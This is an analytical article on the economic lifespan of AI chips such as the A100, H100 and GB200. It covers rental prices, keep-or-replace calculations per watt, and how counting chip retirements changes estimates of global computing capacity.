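Critics such as Michael Burry and Jim Chanos, whose warning about Meta is repeated in DSHR's Blog (2025), mostly argue that chips stop being worth running within two or three years, not that they break. An analyst quoted by Ma (2025) counters that companies still put older chips to good use.

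Rents are the most direct evidence. The figures below for the H100 and A100 come from Zeoli.

| Date | Chip and type of rental | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | H100 | More than $8.00 |
| Mid-2024 | H100, spot | $4.77 |
| Early 2025 | H100, spot | $3.60 |
| October 2025 | H100, one-year contract | $1.70 |
| March 2026 | H100, one-year contract | $2.35 |
| September 2026 | H100, spot | $2.75 |
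| 2020 | A100, Amazon's launch price | $4.10 |
| September 2026 | A100 | $1.02–1.58 |

Spot prices are for immediate use without a long commitment, so they are not directly comparable with contract prices. The H100's contract price rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, when the product was already more than three years old. The A100's rent fell by about 18% a year over six years.

Zeoli estimates that an A100 costs about $0.40 an hour to run, mostly for data center space. It still rents for 2.5 to 4 times that. If the rent kept falling by 18% a year from $1.30, the middle of the range, it would not reach $0.40 until about 2032. In August 2026, CoreWeave signed a contract to rent out A100s until 2029, which suggests that at least one customer expects to need them until then.

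### When to keep a chip and when to replace it

An owner with spare power and space should keep an older chip running as long as its rent exceeds its running cost, because a new chip can be installed without removing the old one.

If power is scarce, the old chip occupies electricity that a new one could use. The owner should then compare what each earns per watt:

keep the old chip if (old rent − old running cost) ÷ old power > (new rent − new running cost − new capital cost) ÷ new power

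Only the new chip has a capital cost here, because the owner has already paid for the old one. If a new system costs K, lasts L years and must earn a yearly return of r, its capital cost is:

capital cost per hour = K × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−L) ÷ hours rented per year

If a GB200 system costs $50,000 per GPU, lasts five years and has to provide a 10% return, each GPU must earn about $13,200 a year to cover its capital cost. Zeoli assumes that a GPU is rented for 6,132 hours a year, or 70% of the time, which makes the capital cost $2.15 per rented hour.

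The table's rent for the GB200 is 2.5 times the H100's contract price, because a GB200 is worth 2.5 H100e and we assume customers pay the same for a unit of computing power on either chip. Its running cost is the H100's $0.40, scaled up for its higher power use. The A100's power use is estimated from its 400-watt rating, with the same allowance for other equipment as the H100.

| Per rented hour | A100 | H100 | New GB200 |
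|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | $1.30 | $2.35 | $5.88 |
| Running cost | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0.58 |
| Capital cost | $0 | $0 | $2.15 |
| Left over | $0.90 | $1.95 | $3.15 |
| Power, including server and network | 0.83 kW | 1.45 kW | 2.09 kW |
| Left over per kilowatt | $1.08 | $1.34 | $1.51 |

On these assumptions, an owner who is short of power should replace both A100s and H100s with GB200s, though the advantage over the H100 is small. The GB200 would have to rent for at least $5.53 an hour to justify replacing the H100, and at least $5.00 to justify replacing the A100.

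Actual Blackwell rents could be above or below those limits. Google's deal with SpaceX works out to about $11.50 per GPU-hour if the chips are Blackwells, which would make replacement very attractive, though that price may include a premium for getting 110,000 GPUs at once. At the $3 an hour that Epoch AI assumed for CoreWeave's Blackwells in 2025, a new GB200 would barely cover its costs, and the owner should keep even the A100.

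Whether to replace an old chip also depends on the new chip's expected life. If the GB200 had to pay for itself in three years instead of five, its capital cost would rise to $3.28 an hour, leaving only $0.97 per kilowatt. Both old chips would then be worth keeping. So if Burry and Chanos are right that new chips have short economic lives, owners have less reason to replace the chips they already have.

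Resale works in the opposite direction, because an owner who could sell an H100 for $10,000 gives up that money by keeping it. Spread over three more years at a 10% return, that amount comes to about $0.66 per rented hour, which lowers the H100's figure from $1.34 to $0.89 per kilowatt. The buyer will presumably run the chip somewhere else, so an estimate of the seller's capacity needs to count the sale as a retirement, but a global estimate does not.

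Replacement can also cost more than the price of the new system. A hall built for A100s may need new cooling and power equipment before it can hold racks of GB200s, and the owner earns nothing from the hall's power supply during the work. These costs are a reason to keep the old chips a little longer.

Peak speed is a crude measure of what a chip can earn per watt. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis instead measures how many AI agents a system can serve at once per megawatt while still responding fast enough for users. SemiAnalysis runs its InferenceMAX benchmark on hundreds of chips every night because software updates keep changing how fast the same hardware runs. An owner who knows what work the chips will do could use results like these in the comparison instead of the 2.5 H100e.

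### What if today's rents don't last?

The critics' best reply is that old chips earn high rents only because chips are temporarily scarce and, as Rihard Jarc argues, because investors subsidize demand. Recent market data give this some support. On-demand capacity had sold out by the spring of 2026, and the H100's rental price has already fallen by about two-thirds since 2023, so another large drop is possible.

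A drop in rents would reduce owners' profits, but it would not necessarily take old chips out of service. In October 2025, when H100 contract rents were at their lowest, they were still more than four times the running cost. From late-2026 levels, rents would have to fall by about 70% for the A100 and 83% for the H100 before they no longer covered running costs.

A fall in demand would also make new chips harder to justify. If all the rents in the table halved, the H100 would have $0.53 left per kilowatt and the A100 $0.30, but a new GB200 would have only $0.10. Owners would stop buying new chips before they stopped running the ones they had. But if there was not enough work for every chip, the oldest and least efficient would probably sit idle first. Those chips would still count as installed capacity, but an estimate of how much computing customers use should leave them out.

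If the chip shortage ended but power stayed scarce, owners would instead replace old chips sooner. Suppose the price of a GB200 system fell from $50,000 to $35,000 per GPU while rents held steady. The new chip would then leave its owner $1.81 per kilowatt, well above the H100's $1.34. The two parts of the critics' reply would therefore have opposite effects, since cheap, plentiful chips would speed up retirement, while weak demand would slow replacement until rents fell close to running costs.

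Late-2026 rents are therefore good evidence that A100s and H100s are in use now, but weaker evidence that they will still be in use in 2029. CoreWeave's contract, which runs to 2029, strengthens that evidence only if the customer can keep paying.

### Work that suits an old chip

As newer chips take over training the largest models, older ones can fine-tune smaller models, run trained models that fit in their memory, and process large batches of data when nobody is waiting for an answer.

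Microsoft's advice to customers who were losing their V100s depended on the type of work. The company recommended machines with H100s for running models at the best value. For offline work where speed was not the main concern, it suggested the T4, a small GPU only about a year newer than the V100.

Academic users also have plenty of work for single GPUs. On Delta, about 74% of 1.4 million jobs used one GPU, and only 2% used five or more. A company that develops the largest models has a different mix of jobs, so an older chip may be more useful to a university than to OpenAI.

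Memory often limits older chips more than computing speed does. Delta's A100s have 40 gigabytes each, compared with 96 on its H100s. A model that does not fit on one chip has to be split among several, which then spend time exchanging data. This is one reason H100e can overstate how useful an old chip is for running large models.

Epoch AI has tried to correct for this with an index that includes memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, measured by this index, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. If no chips were retired, those more than a year old provided about 38% of the computing power but only about 22% of the capacity for agents.

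An old chip eventually adds almost nothing to a company's capacity. Epoch AI estimates that a GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of a P100. If each P100 used 250 watts, the 200 needed to match one GB300 would use 50 kilowatts. The GB300 needs less than 2.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network. The P100s that Google withdrew in 2026 may have worked perfectly, but removing them hardly changed its total computing power.

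### How much retirement changes a total

The effect of retirement can be calculated from the growth rate. Suppose the total capacity ever bought grows by a factor of g each year. If today's total is 1, the total n years ago was g^−n, and everything bought by then is now more than n years old:

share older than n years = g^−n

Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that capacity, measured in H100 equivalents, has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, chips more than three years old make up 3.3^−3, or about 3%, of all the computing power ever sold. If growth were only 1.3-fold a year, they would make up about 45%.

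An analyst has to choose when to stop counting a chip. The last column below shows how the total changes if every chip retires after three years instead of six:

ratio = (1 − g^−3) ÷ (1 − g^−6) = 1 ÷ (1 + g^−3)

| Yearly growth | Older than 3 years | Older than 6 years | Three-year total ÷ six-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3× | 2.8% | 0.1% | 0.97 |
| 2.5× | 6.4% | 0.4% | 0.94 |
| 1.6× | 24.4% | 6.0% | 0.80 |
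| 1.3× | 45.5% | 20.7% | 0.69 |

At 3.3-fold annual growth, counting three years of purchases instead of six lowers the estimate by 3%, far less than the uncertainty in chip prices. At 1.3-fold growth, it lowers the estimate by 31%. With no growth, it would lower the estimate by 50%, because the six-year total would contain twice as many years of equal purchases.

The 2.5-fold row is closest to current growth. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly 6-fold in 2023. The formula, however, uses growth in total computing power, which matches growth in additions only when growth is steady. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025, for example, additions grew 2.7-fold but the total tripled.

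CoreWeave, for example, had 17,000 GPUs at the end of 2022 and about 497,000 three years later. Even if it had kept all the original GPUs, they would have made up only 3.4% of its chips and a smaller share of its computing power. Including or excluding them therefore makes almost no difference to an estimate of its capacity.

Random failures can matter more than a fixed retirement age, because they also remove young chips. If chips fail at a constant yearly rate f, the share of all chips ever bought that still work is:

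share still working = ln g ÷ (ln g + f)

With 2.5-fold growth, 99% of accelerators would still be working at the failure rate of Delta's H100s, but only 75% would be at the rate of 0.3 that *GATE* takes from Titan. Applying Titan's rate to a modern fleet would therefore lower the estimate by about a quarter, while a strict three-year cutoff would lower it by only 6%.

### Why chip counts change more than computing power

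The number of chips grows more slowly than their total computing power because each new generation is faster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the leading systems became 2.5 times as powerful each year, with the number of chips and the performance per chip each growing about 1.6-fold. If a company's fleet grew at these rates, chips more than three years old would make up 24% of its chips but provide 6% of its computing power. Excluding chips after three years instead of six would lower the chip count by 20% and the H100e total by 6%.

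Nvidia's past sales show the same pattern. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2024, Hopper chips provided 77% of the computing power of Nvidia's AI hardware, the A100's generation 21% and the V100's 2%. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100 and a V100 about an eighth, so leaving out the two older generations would cut the computing power by 23% and the number of chips by about 52%.

Estimates based on money fall between the two, because the price of newer chips rises, but less than their speed does. Zeoli calculates that if a fleet grows by 50% a year and chips last six years, 61% of them are no more than two years old. If the original cost of a company's servers grew at that rate, excluding those more than three years old would lower the balance by 23%. An analyst who works from a property balance should therefore pay more attention to retirements than one who adds up H100e.

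### How Epoch AI counts retired chips

In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its totals. It says many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service, and that retirements have little effect while sales are growing so fast. It assumes a typical life of three to six years and acknowledges that some chips from 2022 may already be gone.

The data also leave out older chips that are still running, because coverage starts in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other chip designers. Leaving them out makes the totals too low, which partly offsets the overcount from including retired chips.

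Both errors are small in H100e. At 2.5-fold growth a year, chips from the last two years provide 84% of all the computing power ever sold. Epoch AI's earlier data on Nvidia imply that A100s and related chips totaled about 830,000 H100e at the end of 2024. If all of them had stopped working during 2025, the worldwide total of about 20 million H100e at the end of that year would have been at most 4% too high.

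Those earlier data do seem to remove some old chips. The total for the V100's generation fell by about a quarter during 2023, and a running total of sales cannot fall. An analyst who combines Epoch AI's older and newer figures should check whether each counts sales or surviving chips.

The simple sum will become less reliable if growth slows, but not immediately, because the share of computing power in chips more than three years old depends only on growth over the past three years. Suppose the world's total computing power grows 2.5-fold in 2027, 1.8-fold in 2028 and 1.3-fold in 2029. By the end of 2029, chips bought before 2027 would account for 17% of all computing power ever sold. Many of them would be H100s and Blackwells, and a global estimate would then need evidence of how many were still running.
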